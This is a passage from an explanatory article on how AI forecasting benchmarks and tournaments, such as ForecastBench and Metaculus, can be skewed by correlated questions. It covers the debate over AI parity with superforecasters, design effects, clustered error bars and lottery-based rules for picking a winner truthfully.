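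FutureX and Prophet Arena are two other benchmarks with live questions. Chai and colleagues report two FutureX scores, the share of exactly correct answers and a measure that gives partial credit when an answer consists of several items. Neither requires a probability, so a system can bet on one outcome without worsening its expected score. In the coin model, a system that always answers heads is right on two-thirds of the flips when Z = 1 and on one-third when Z = 0, for an average of one-half. A system that answers heads on half of the flips and tails on the rest also averages one-half, with much less variation. Always answering heads gives a system a better chance of first place, but under a proper score it would also worsen the system's expected score.

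AI trading contests rank systems by profit, and most portfolios gain or lose together when the market moves. An AI system that happens to hold short positions in a falling market can therefore win for the same reason some M6 teams apparently did.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 superforecasters still had a modest lead on ForecastBench over the best language model, GPT-4.5. In 2026 the rankings began to change, and people disagreed about what that meant.

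In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below it as more questions resolved. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the earlier result noise in a small sample and points out that the preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions, where plentiful historical data gives AI systems an advantage. On the main leaderboard's market questions, superforecasters led the nearest AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8 at that point.

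A system can join the preliminary leaderboard when 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. A common movement in share prices over those days could explain why all four DeepMind models did well at first and three later fell back. A run of unrelated lucky answers could also explain it. Good Judgment doesn't report which questions caused the changes, so there is no evidence that a shared event was responsible.

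By July, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 submissions above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, with three from one company, Torchcast, in the top places. On the main leaderboard, Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested whether the leading AI systems differed from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the institute couldn't rule out equal accuracy for any of them. That doesn't prove they were equal, and the institute claimed in its headline only that the models had "likely" reached parity. It added that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

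Good Judgment objected that the institute was comparing the latest AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they forecast better in teams, and had little chance to update their forecasts. It adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. It also argues that the leading systems may be relying on market prices rather than forecasting independently.

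The institute had already conceded part of this, listing the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and announcing a new round with superforecasters for the fall. The teamwork objection limits what "parity" means, since a system that equals superforecasters working alone may not equal them in a team. But it gives no reason to think the measured scores are wrong. The objection about market prices applies to both sides, since according to Dominus the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them in their reasoning.

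Some of the movement in the published numbers came from the scale. ForecastBench converts scores to a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and answering 0.5 every time gives 50. For market questions, Dominus reconstructs the formula as

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{C+a}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the entrant's Brier score minus the market's, and $C$ is the average Brier score of the market price over all resolved market questions. Between April and August 2026, $C$ rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed in two years and their $a$ stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6.

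A change in $C$ moves every entrant in the same direction, so the ranking changes only when an entrant's own $a$ changes or a new entry arrives. The best AI entry's index of 75.8 in April corresponds to an $a$ of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market. The leader in August, listed as Cassi-2026-05-10, had an $a$ of −0.0220. Cassi described improvements to its system, so real progress is a plausible explanation. But its lead over the superforecasters is only 0.005, much less than a lucky lean can add in the coin model.

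Systems join the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, but their ranks can still change after that. Dominus cites the institute's own analysis of market questions, in which only about 70 percent of the systems in the top quarter stayed there.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, in which the AI system did about as well as the market. The superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they put the probability of a rate cut at 100 percent and the market's figure was in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 1 instead of 0.92 improves a Brier score by less than 0.01 when the event happens. One such success also doesn't show whether forecasters have better judgment or are habitually overconfident. The superforecasters' longer record on Fed decisions is better evidence, and Good Judgment says it has consistently beaten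 the market, but rate decisions in the same year depend on the same inflation and employment figures.

Metaculus allows a more direct comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals' lead over the bots has almost disappeared. It fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and then, according to Wilson, to 0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Good Judgment mentions that the professionals had led "by a large margin" in every competition, which was true of several earlier tournaments.

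The individual rankings changed far more than the scores between those last two tournaments. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, but the change in the bot team's score could easily be chance (p = 0.784). When entrants' scores are this close, small differences in the questions can reorder them.

### Whether AI systems make such bets

A leaderboard can reward such bets unintentionally only if some systems consistently lean toward the same outcome of a shared event, and the models that Paleka and colleagues knew of often answered related questions inconsistently. A model that assumes a Republican president on one question and a Democratic one on the next gains on some questions and loses on others, so its errors partly cancel out.

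Earlier AI systems did poorly on conditional questions, and it is unclear how well newer ones handle them. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute was working on a new benchmark for conditional questions. Better conditional reasoning would allow a system to average properly over both outcomes of an election. But if a system unintentionally committed to one outcome, better conditional reasoning would also make its forecasts more consistent with that outcome, and so more likely to be all right or all wrong together.

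The strongest evidence against widespread betting is that many systems follow market prices closely. A market price already averages over the possible outcomes of an election, so a system that copies prices behaves roughly like a calibrated forecaster. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts and found that 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. For one entry in the top 30, 67 percent of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, and almost any competent system would agree with the market on those. The comparison also leaves out dataset questions, which make up half of the overall score.

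A system can acquire a consistent lean from the way it combines its own answers. Many bots run a model several times and aggregate the results. Suppose that each run silently assumes an election winner and picks the Republican 60 percent of the time. On the student loan question, it then answers 0.8 or 0.3. The mean of many runs is 0.6, which is the right answer for someone who gives the Republican a 60 percent chance. But the median is usually one of the two extremes, and it is 0.8 whenever most runs assumed a Republican. With an odd number of runs, the median follows the Republican branch this often:

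| Runs per question | Share of questions answered as if the Republican had won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

If each run assumes a winner and the developer takes the median forecast, adding runs to reduce noise would turn a mild lean toward one winner into a nearly complete commitment to it. Real runs may not assume a winner so clearly, but developers often take medians. The highest-placed open-source bot in the spring Metaculus tournament takes the median of several models' forecasts by default.

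Prompts can also tilt many bots' forecasts in the same direction. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly. This is reasonable advice, since 67 percent of the binary questions in the spring tournament resolved no. But all the bots with this prompt would tend to gain in a quiet season and lose in a turbulent one. The 2022 contestant who thought that expecting little change had served him well benefited from a similar tilt.

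Different developers' systems also have a lot in common. All of the top ten survey respondents in the spring tournament used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus found that combining the two best bots improved on the best one alone, that teams of two to ten did about equally well, and that much larger teams did worse. Shared errors would explain why adding bots stopped helping so early, but so would the weaker forecasts of the lower-ranked bots. At least one bot maker included xAI's Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models.

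If most AI systems lean the same way on an event, that lean hardly affects their ranking against one another, but it matters more in comparisons with people. In the coin model, suppose every AI system forecasts 0.6 and every human forecasts 0.5. Over 100 flips, the AI systems are about equally likely to all beat the humans or all lose to them. Several systems passing superforecasters in the same few months would then be weaker evidence of skill than several independent successes.

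ForecastBench publishes each submission's forecasts a day after they are due, so researchers could test for such bets directly. Before an event is decided, a researcher could identify the questions that depend on it, then check whether a system's forecasts differ from market prices in the direction that one particular outcome would imply. A consistent difference across dozens of questions would show that the system leans toward that outcome. To tell a bet from an honest disagreement with the market, the researcher would also have to ask the system how likely the event is and compare its forecasts with the probabilities that follow from that estimate.

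## How much evidence a set of linked questions contains

A thousand forecasting questions that share a cause can provide no more evidence than a few unrelated ones. A formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of unrelated questions.

Suppose the answers to $m$ questions all have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr].$$

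For $n$ independent answers, it is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Survey researchers call the denominator the design effect. They need it because people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) takes it from a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish and tests it on AI benchmarks.

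In the coin-flip model, $r$ is 1/9. Ten flips count as 5 independent ones, 100 count as about 8, and 1,000 count as just under 9. As $m$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so no number of flips counts as more than 9 independent flips.

This calculation applies to the average outcome, here the share of heads. A comparison of two forecasters depends instead on how strongly the differences between their scores are correlated across questions. When the heads bettor competes with the calibrated forecaster, the difference on each flip depends only on whether it lands heads, so the differences also have a correlation of 1/9 and the limit of 9 still applies.

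Suppose one forecaster always says 0.5, while a rival says 0.6 on half of the flips and 0.4 on the other half. If the hidden coin favors heads, it helps the rival's 0.6 forecasts as much as it hurts the 0.4 forecasts, so its effect cancels out and 100 flips count as slightly more than 100 independent ones. Linked questions can therefore be good evidence about forecasters who differ only in what they know about each question, even though they can be poor evidence about forecasters who lean different ways on the shared event.

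### Blocks, chains and a common bias

The pattern of the correlations matters as well as their size. Frongillo and colleagues also consider a "sticky" chain, in which each event tends to repeat the result of the one before. The table shows the effective number for this chain and for the patterns described earlier. Every marginal probability is one half, and each event in the chain matches the previous one 60 percent of the time.

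| Pattern | Effective number, 100 questions | Effective number, 1,000 questions | Entropy, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 1,000 | 100 bits |
| Sticky chain | 67 | 667 | 97 bits |
| Separate blocks of ten identical events | 10 | 100 | 10 bits |
| Hidden coin, chance of heads 2/3 or 1/3 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 93 bits |
| Hidden coin, chance of heads 3/4 or 1/4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 82 bits |
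| All identical | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

With 100 questions, the blocks and the 2/3-or-1/3 coin have similar average correlations over all pairs, 1/11 for the blocks and 1/9 for the coin. But another 900 questions in blocks of ten add ninety independent events, while another 900 flips still depend on the same coin. In the chain, neighboring events have a correlation of 0.2, higher than any pair in the coin model, yet the evidence keeps growing as questions are added because the correlation fades with distance.

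The last column shows why Frongillo and colleagues reject entropy as a measure of evidence. Entropy measures how unpredictable the full list of outcomes is, and a fair coin toss has one bit. A hundred flips with a common bias of 3/4 or 1/4 have about 82 bits, eight times as many as the blocks, but count as fewer than four independent questions. Most of their entropy comes from the luck of individual flips, which averages out. The ranking of the heads bettor and the calibrated forecaster depends mainly on the hidden coin, which contributes at most one bit.

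Frongillo and colleagues propose a different measure, $(b,c)$-block correlation. Each event has a block of at most $b$ events, including itself, that may influence it strongly. Learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block must change the event's probability by less than $c$, whatever those outcomes are. Blocks can overlap, and event A can belong to event B's block even if B doesn't belong to A's.

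For separate blocks of ten identical events, $b$ is 10 and $c$ can be as close to zero as we like. In the sticky chain, the block can consist of an event and its two neighbors. Knowing every outcome outside the block then moves the event's probability from 0.5 to at most 0.54. With a hidden coin, no small block gives a small $c$. Someone who has seen most of the other flips can tell how the hidden coin landed, and knowing that moves the next flip's probability by about 1/4 in Frongillo and colleagues' version and 1/6 in Paleka and colleagues'.

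Frongillo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average of $m$ such outcomes differs from its expected value by at most about $c$ plus a term that shrinks as $m$ grows. Adding questions therefore does not reduce the $c$ part of the error. In the coin model, the share of heads ends up about 1/6 away from one half, however many flips there are.

The main example is a set of local elections for national representatives. A presidential nominee or a party's platform affects turnout everywhere and shifts every race a little, and $c$ has to cover these shifts. A ballot measure or a statewide election can have a larger effect, but only within its state. Each race's block therefore consists of the races in its state, and $b$ is the largest number of races in any state. Hundreds of races contain a good deal of evidence if national shifts are small, but if a national shift can move every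 race by ten points, forecasters who guessed its direction may look skilled in all fifty states.

Block correlation with a small $b$ and $c$ is enough for reliable selection, and the number of events that the proposed rule needs grows with the square of $b$. Frongillo and colleagues don't know whether this condition is necessary, so other patterns of correlation might also allow an organizer to find a good forecaster.

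### No rule works for every pattern

Organizers might hope for a cleverer rule that finds the best forecaster whatever the correlations are. Witkowski and colleagues prove that none exists.

A rule is limit accurate if enough events will always make it reliable. More exactly, for any gap in expected score between the best forecaster and the runner-up, and any probability below 1, there must be some number of events beyond which the rule picks the best forecaster with more than that probability. No rule, even one that uses a lottery, is limit accurate for every joint distribution of the events. In the extreme case, all the events are copies of the first one, so the organizer learns nothing from any outcome after the first.

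This problem can arise even when the events aren't identical. Suppose the organizer of a coin-flip contest doesn't know whether Z came from a fair toss or was certain to be 1. The calibrated forecaster is better in the first case and the heads bettor in the second. If about two-thirds of the flips land heads, the results fit both cases equally well. Always choosing the heads bettor after such a result would be wrong half the time if the toss was fair. Always choosing the calibrated forecaster would be wrong every time if Z was certain to be 1. No rule can be right more than two-thirds of the time in both cases, even with a million flips.

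Frongillo and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity. They consider a forecaster who reports the common bias to be a poor one if nobody could have known that bias, but they acknowledge that the forecaster might have had real information.

The impossibility result applies to the worst patterns of correlation. Reliable selection may still be possible under milder ones, such as when the questions fall into many separate blocks. But an organizer who relies on a large number of questions has to assume something about how they are linked.

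### Error bars that allow for groups

Benchmark results often come with a standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the organizers repeated the test with new questions. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the individual question scores by the square root of the number of questions, which is correct only if the questions are independent.

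Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions in ten groups of ten, and all the questions in a group resolve the same way. Forecaster A has the better Brier score by 0.1 on every question in seven groups, and B has the better score by 0.1 in the other three. Each group amounts to one comparison, so A has won seven out of ten, which could easily be luck. The usual formula treats the 100 questions as independent. It gives A's average lead of 0.04 a standard error of 0.009 and an interval from 0.022 to 0.058, which makes A seem clearly better.

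A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If $d_i$ is the score difference on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference over all $n$ questions, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Bigl(\sum_{i\text{ in group}}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}.$$

When the deviations within groups are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the usual one, but deviations that point the same way add up and make it larger. In the example, the clustered standard error is 0.029, and the interval runs from −0.017 to 0.097, which includes zero.

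Resampling gives a similar answer. The analyst randomly draws ten groups from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates A's lead. Repeating this thousands of times produces a spread of results that estimates the uncertainty. A's lead disappears or reverses in about 15 percent of the resamples. If the analyst wrongly draws 100 individual questions instead of ten groups, the lead disappears or reverses in fewer than one in 10,000 resamples.

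Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors for AI benchmarks and found that they can be much larger than the usual ones. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the usual formula implied. On MGSM, which contains the same math problems in many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

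Miller also advises evaluators to compare two models by the difference in their scores on each question, as in the example above. This removes variation that affects both models equally, such as differences in question difficulty. It also removes much of the effect of two forecasters leaning the same way on a shared event, but clustering still has to account for leans in opposite directions.

Evaluators have only partly adopted these methods. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, argues that the statistics have long been available but that evaluators still lacked a standard, tested tool. Some recent work does resample whole groups. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which studies whether agreement among models indicates accuracy, resamples groups first and then cases within them.

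Forecasting benchmarks differ in what they resample. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes Prophet Arena, resamples individual data points. *OracleProto* (2026) resamples questions, keeping a model's three attempts at each one together. This method avoids counting repeated attempts as separate evidence, but it still treats two questions about the same election as unrelated.

Even a weak link between questions could widen the uncertainty in a comparison. In spring 2026, the bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points, and Metaculus gave an ordinary 95 percent interval of −4.87 to 2.37. If the score differences had an average correlation of 0.01, the 99 shared questions would contain as much evidence as 50 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about −6.3 to 3.8. Neither side would be clearly ahead under either interval, but the wider one would allow for a larger real difference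 in either direction.

### Too few groups

Clustering works poorly with few groups, because the analyst has little data for estimating how much groups differ. Qiu measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each math problem from a template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the model's true score 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85 percent.

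Qiu repeated the test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from twelve code repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories produced intervals that contained the true score 53 percent of the time. With 40 tasks from one repository, the intervals never contained it, because every resample contained the same tasks.

The coin model has the same problem. If Z = 1, the heads bettor's average Brier score over 1,000 flips will be about 0.028 better than the calibrated forecaster's, with an ordinary interval from about 0.018 to 0.038. Over many tosses of the hidden coin, however, the bettor's score is 0.028 worse. The correct standard error is about eleven times the ordinary one, but nobody can calculate it from these flips because they all share one value of Z.

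Qiu estimates the correlation from other data and widens the interval to match. On SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to bring the intervals close to 95 percent reliability, even for tasks from a single repository. A forecasting benchmark can't use exactly the same method, because other entrants' scores on the same questions depend on the same outcome of the shared event. The organizers would need results from other periods.

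### Decades of elections

New periods can be slow to arrive. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. They first compared a forecaster who has a fixed chance of naming each winner correctly with a pundit who flips a coin, and asked when the forecaster would have a 95 percent chance of having the better record.

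A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time needs 6 elections, or 24 years. One who is right 75 percent of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had been over the previous four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. At 55 percent, it takes 2,236 years.

Grimmer and colleagues also scored probability forecasts. If the favorite's true chance is 0.89 in every election, a forecaster who always says 0.89 needs 28 years to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score than one who always says 0.5. If the rival always says 0.85, the forecaster needs 2,588 years.

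Forecasters also make predictions for every state, which might seem to provide far more evidence. Grimmer and colleagues explain why it doesn't provide as much as people might expect. Suppose a forecaster has the same chance of being right in each of $N$ states, over $T$ elections, and any two results from the same election have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

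$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

This is the design-effect formula in another form. Adding states reduces only the first term, so reducing the second requires more elections. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 51 results in each election (the fifty states and Washington, D.C.) would count as about 4.6 independent results, and dividing them into counties could never raise that number above 5.

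For a more realistic test, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate elections, including the correlations between states. The table shows how long it would take to distinguish a forecaster who used the true model from each of four others.

| Rival forecast | By state-level Brier score | By absolute error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 years | 156 years |
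| The Cycle | 68 years | 2,612 years |
| The Economist | 84 years | More than 4,000 years |
| PredictIt | 88 years | 176 years |

These figures don't show which real forecast was best, because the simulation assumes FiveThirtyEight's model is correct. They are also optimistic, because the simulation keeps politics and polling the same for thousands of years. Using state results speeds up the comparison considerably, but it still takes decades.

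Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on The Economist's forecasts, disputed part of this in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He argued that judging forecasts by the winner alone ignores the vote margin. Forecasters could tell in advance that the elections of 1984 and 1996 were not toss-ups, so it shouldn't take a century to show that they do better than a coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues replied that if a forecaster had been right 85 percent of the time since 1980, we couldn't distinguish them from a coin-flipper until 2028.

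Gelman has the stronger argument about coin-flippers, because a forecast of a ten-point margin is much easier to check than a forecast of a win. But a national polling error shifts many states' margins in the same direction, so margins still provide limited evidence about which of two good forecasters is better. Gelman agrees that accuracy alone can't distinguish between the reasonable forecasts.

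AI benchmarks don't have to take as long, because many of their questions depend on events that happen more often than presidential elections. Evidence can accumulate quickly if those events are separate from one another.

### Finding the groups

Clustering requires somebody to decide which questions belong together. This is easy when ten questions refer to the same passage, but harder with forecasting questions, because they can share a cause that nobody has thought of.

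Metaculus addressed this in 2024 with rules and human judgment. One of its examples is a set of questions asking which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain of mpox. Either the virus spreads and many answers are yes, or it stays contained and most are no. For a group of $N$ logically related questions, Metaculus proposed giving each one the weight

$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

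By this formula, 15 questions count as 3.75, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 between any two of them. The staff used their judgment for similar questions that weren't logically related, and Metaculus acknowledged that it saw no fully objective method.

The choice of weights can change the rankings. On a provisional leaderboard from September 2024, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th, partly because that bot had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Unlike clustering, which changes only the error bars, weighting changes the scores.

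Software can look for groups of related questions by comparing their wording. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) converted test prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and grouped those that were close together. Their model estimates the number of groups from the data. On tests of whether language models resist attacks, they found that ordinary methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

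This works when similar wording comes with similar results, as it often does for variations on one attack. It would be less reliable for forecasting. The questions about student loan collections and the Paris climate agreement share almost no words, but both depended on the 2024 election. Two similarly worded questions about rainfall on different continents might be almost independent.

Outcomes from a single period don't reveal a shared cause. In the coin model, a statistician who saw only the flips from one toss of the hidden coin would find them independent and see no sign that another toss of the hidden coin could have changed the chance of heads.

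An analyst can also find groups that don't reflect a shared source. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. The design-effect formula predicted that drawing whole groups would make scores vary 3.14 times as much, close to the measured 2.87. But the extra variation came from changes in the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals were wide enough.

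A cautious organizer could treat all the questions from one season as a single group, since any of them might share a cause. That would require many seasons, but the spring 2026 tournament was only the fifth in Metaculus' series, and developers had changed their bots between seasons.

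## Rules for picking a winner that keep forecasts honest

An organizer who can't get more independent questions can still change how the winner is chosen from the scores. Researchers have proposed several rules to replace picking the highest scorer. Under these rules, an entrant who wants to win should report roughly what she believes. Most of them choose the winner partly at random.

### Why chance has to play a part

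A rule for picking a winner is strictly truthful if an honest report always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always names the same winner for the same forecasts and outcomes, is strictly truthful.

The proof is a counting argument. Take a contest with one question, and hold the rivals' forecasts fixed. Each report a forecaster could make wins either never, only if the answer is yes, only if it is no, or always. But she can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so at least two of them, say 0.6 and 0.7, must win in exactly the same cases. If she believes 0.6, reporting 0.7 gives her the same chance of winning. With $m$ questions there are $2^m$ possible lists of outcomes, and so $2^{2^m}$ possible sets of lists on which a report could win. That number is more than $10^{308}$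 for ten questions, but it is finite, so some different reports must still win in exactly the same cases.

This shows that honesty can't always be strictly best, but it doesn't show that forecasters always gain by lying. For example, if an organizer gave the prize to whoever registered first, nobody would have a reason to misreport, because the forecasts wouldn't affect who won. The hard part is making forecasts matter without rewarding distortion. A lottery can do this because a slightly better forecast can slightly raise a forecaster's chance of winning, instead of making no difference or deciding the winner outright.

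### One draw for the whole contest

The obvious lottery, which gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to her score (again 1 minus the Brier score), can reward dishonest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes 0.5 and faces a rival who reports 1. If she reports honestly, she wins 43 percent of the time when the answer is yes and always when it is no, because the rival then scores zero, for an average of 71 percent. If she reports 0.8, she wins 49 percent of the time when the answer is yes and still always when it is no, for an average of 74 percent. Exaggerating helps her because the lottery divides her score by the total score, which makes her points worth more in some outcomes than in others.

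Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, subtracts instead of dividing. On one question with $n$ entrants, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S_j\right).$$

Each entrant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how her score compares with her rivals' average. The chances always add up to 1, and none is negative because $S$ lies between 0 and 1. For a contest with many questions, the organizer averages each entrant's chances over all the questions and uses those averages to draw one winner. Holding the lottery on a single randomly chosen question would give each entrant the same chance of winning as averaging does.

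In the earlier example, one forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8 and the other believes 0.9. Under ELF, the first no longer gains by exaggerating. She expects to win 50.5 percent of the time if she reports 0.8, but 49.9 percent if she reports 0.91.

ELF rewards truthful reports however strongly the questions are linked. A forecaster's reports affect her chance of winning only through her own scores, which the organizer adds up. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when its parts are correlated, so her best report on each question is her marginal probability. Her rivals may know more than she does, and their scores may depend on the same hidden event, but her reports don't change their scores.

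Some earlier rules lack this protection. Witkowski and colleagues analyze one that multiplies each forecaster's score by a factor based on other people's reports. In their example, an expert who believes the probability is 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.84. This is because the expert's less-informed rivals tend to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen, which makes the factor larger in those cases.

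Applied to the three forecasters in the coin model, the formula gives these chances:

| Forecaster | Always says | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1/2 | 0.250 | 34.3% |
| Heads bettor | 2/3 | 0.278 | 32.9% |
| Tails bettor | 1/3 | 0.278 | 32.9% |

The chances are the same for ten flips as for ten thousand, whether or not the flips share a hidden coin. Under the highest-score-wins rule, the calibrated forecaster won only 4 percent of contests with 100 linked flips, so ELF greatly improves her chances. But ELF barely differs from picking a winner at random, which would give each forecaster a 33.3 percent chance.

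In a contest with $n$ entrants, no entrant's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even the best forecaster has a very small chance of winning a large contest. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 173 bots. In a field that size, a perfect bot would win about 1.2 percent of the time, even if the other 172 bots were certain and wrong on every question.

The reward for honesty is just as small. Misreporting every question by $d$ lowers an entrant's chance of winning by $d^2/n$. With 100 entrants and a single $50,000 prize, being off by 0.1 on every question costs $5 on average. ELF removes the reason to exaggerate, but it gives entrants very little reason to be careful or do research.

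Other lotteries may not be able to do much better than ELF. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that ELF picks the more accurate forecaster at least as often as any other truthful rule that treats entrants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favors the more accurate one. They also prove that no smooth, truthful rule that treats entrants alike can reliably favor forecasters with better expected log scores, because the log score has no lower limit. An organizer who ranks by log score would have to switch to a bounded score, such as the Brier score, before using this kind of lottery.

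### A draw for every question

Witkowski and colleagues' second rule, I-ELF, is meant to choose good forecasters more reliably when there are many independent events. The organizer runs a separate ELF lottery for each event and awards a point to its winner. The entrant with the most points wins the prize, and a random draw breaks ties.

A small advantage on each question can now build up. If the coins are fair and independent, the calibrated forecaster wins 34.3 percent of the lotteries and each bettor wins 32.9 percent. After enough flips, the calibrated forecaster will almost certainly have the most points.

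I-ELF is strictly truthful only under what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. A forecaster must believe that the outcome of one event, and her rivals' reports on it, are unrelated to the outcomes of other events and the reports on them. She can then treat each lottery separately, and a better chance of winning any one of them can only help her.

The hidden coin violates this condition. Suppose it has landed so that each flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. The heads bettor wins 35.6 percent of the lotteries, the calibrated forecaster 34.3 percent and the tails bettor 30.1 percent. If the hidden coin lands the other way, the two bettors trade places. The calibrated forecaster is second in both cases, and with enough flips she loses to whichever bettor guessed right.

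The table shows roughly how often the calibrated forecaster wins the contest, using a normal approximation to the number of points.

| Flips | Independent fair coins | Shared hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 5% |

With 100 linked flips, she is still more likely to win than either bettor, each of whom wins about 31 percent of the time. This is because I-ELF's lotteries add so much luck to a short contest that they hide differences between the forecasters, including the bettor's advantage, and not because I-ELF can tell a lucky bet from skill. The same noise greatly lowers her chances when the flips are independent. With 100 fair coins, the highest-score-wins rule would have picked her 91 percent of the time.

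As the contest gets longer, the lotteries average out and the incentive to misreport returns. With 10,000 linked flips, a calibrated forecaster facing these two rivals could raise her chance of winning from about 5 to about 25 percent by copying one of them.

In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) worked out how many independent events I-ELF (which they call ELF) needs to pick a forecaster whose expected Brier score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The original analysis implied a number that grows with the square of the number of entrants, $n$, or on the order of a million events for 100 entrants and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They reduced this to about $n\log n$ and showed that I-ELF can't need fewer.

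The limit comes from a contest between one perfect forecaster and $n-1$ others who are always certain and wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability $2/n$, and each of the others wins with probability slightly below $1/n$. Because there are many others, one of them will probably collect more points than the perfect forecaster unless the contest is long.

### Giving better scores exponentially better chances

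Frongillo and colleagues propose borrowing a method from machine learning called multiplicative weights. The organizer adds up each entrant's scores over all the questions and makes a single draw, in which entrant $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp\left(\eta\sum_t S_{it}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\eta\sum_t S_{jt}\right)}.$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how much a lead raises an entrant's chance of winning. At zero, every entrant has the same chance. As $\eta$ grows, the rule gets closer to always picking the highest scorer. With $\eta = 0.0025$, an entrant who is 100 points ahead of a rival has 1.28 times the rival's chance, and one who is 1,000 points ahead has about 12 times the rival's chance.

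A low learning rate keeps forecasts nearly honest. One question can change an entrant's total by at most one point, and at a low rate the exponential curve is almost straight over that range. Her chance of winning therefore rises almost in proportion to her score on that question, and because the scoring rule is proper, she maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for independent events, an entrant can always improve on a report more than $4\eta$ from her belief, whatever her rivals do. At $\eta = 0.0025$, she has no reason to misreport by more than 0.01.

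The cost is the length of the contest. For independent events, the guarantee requires

$$m=\frac{200\,\ln(2n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

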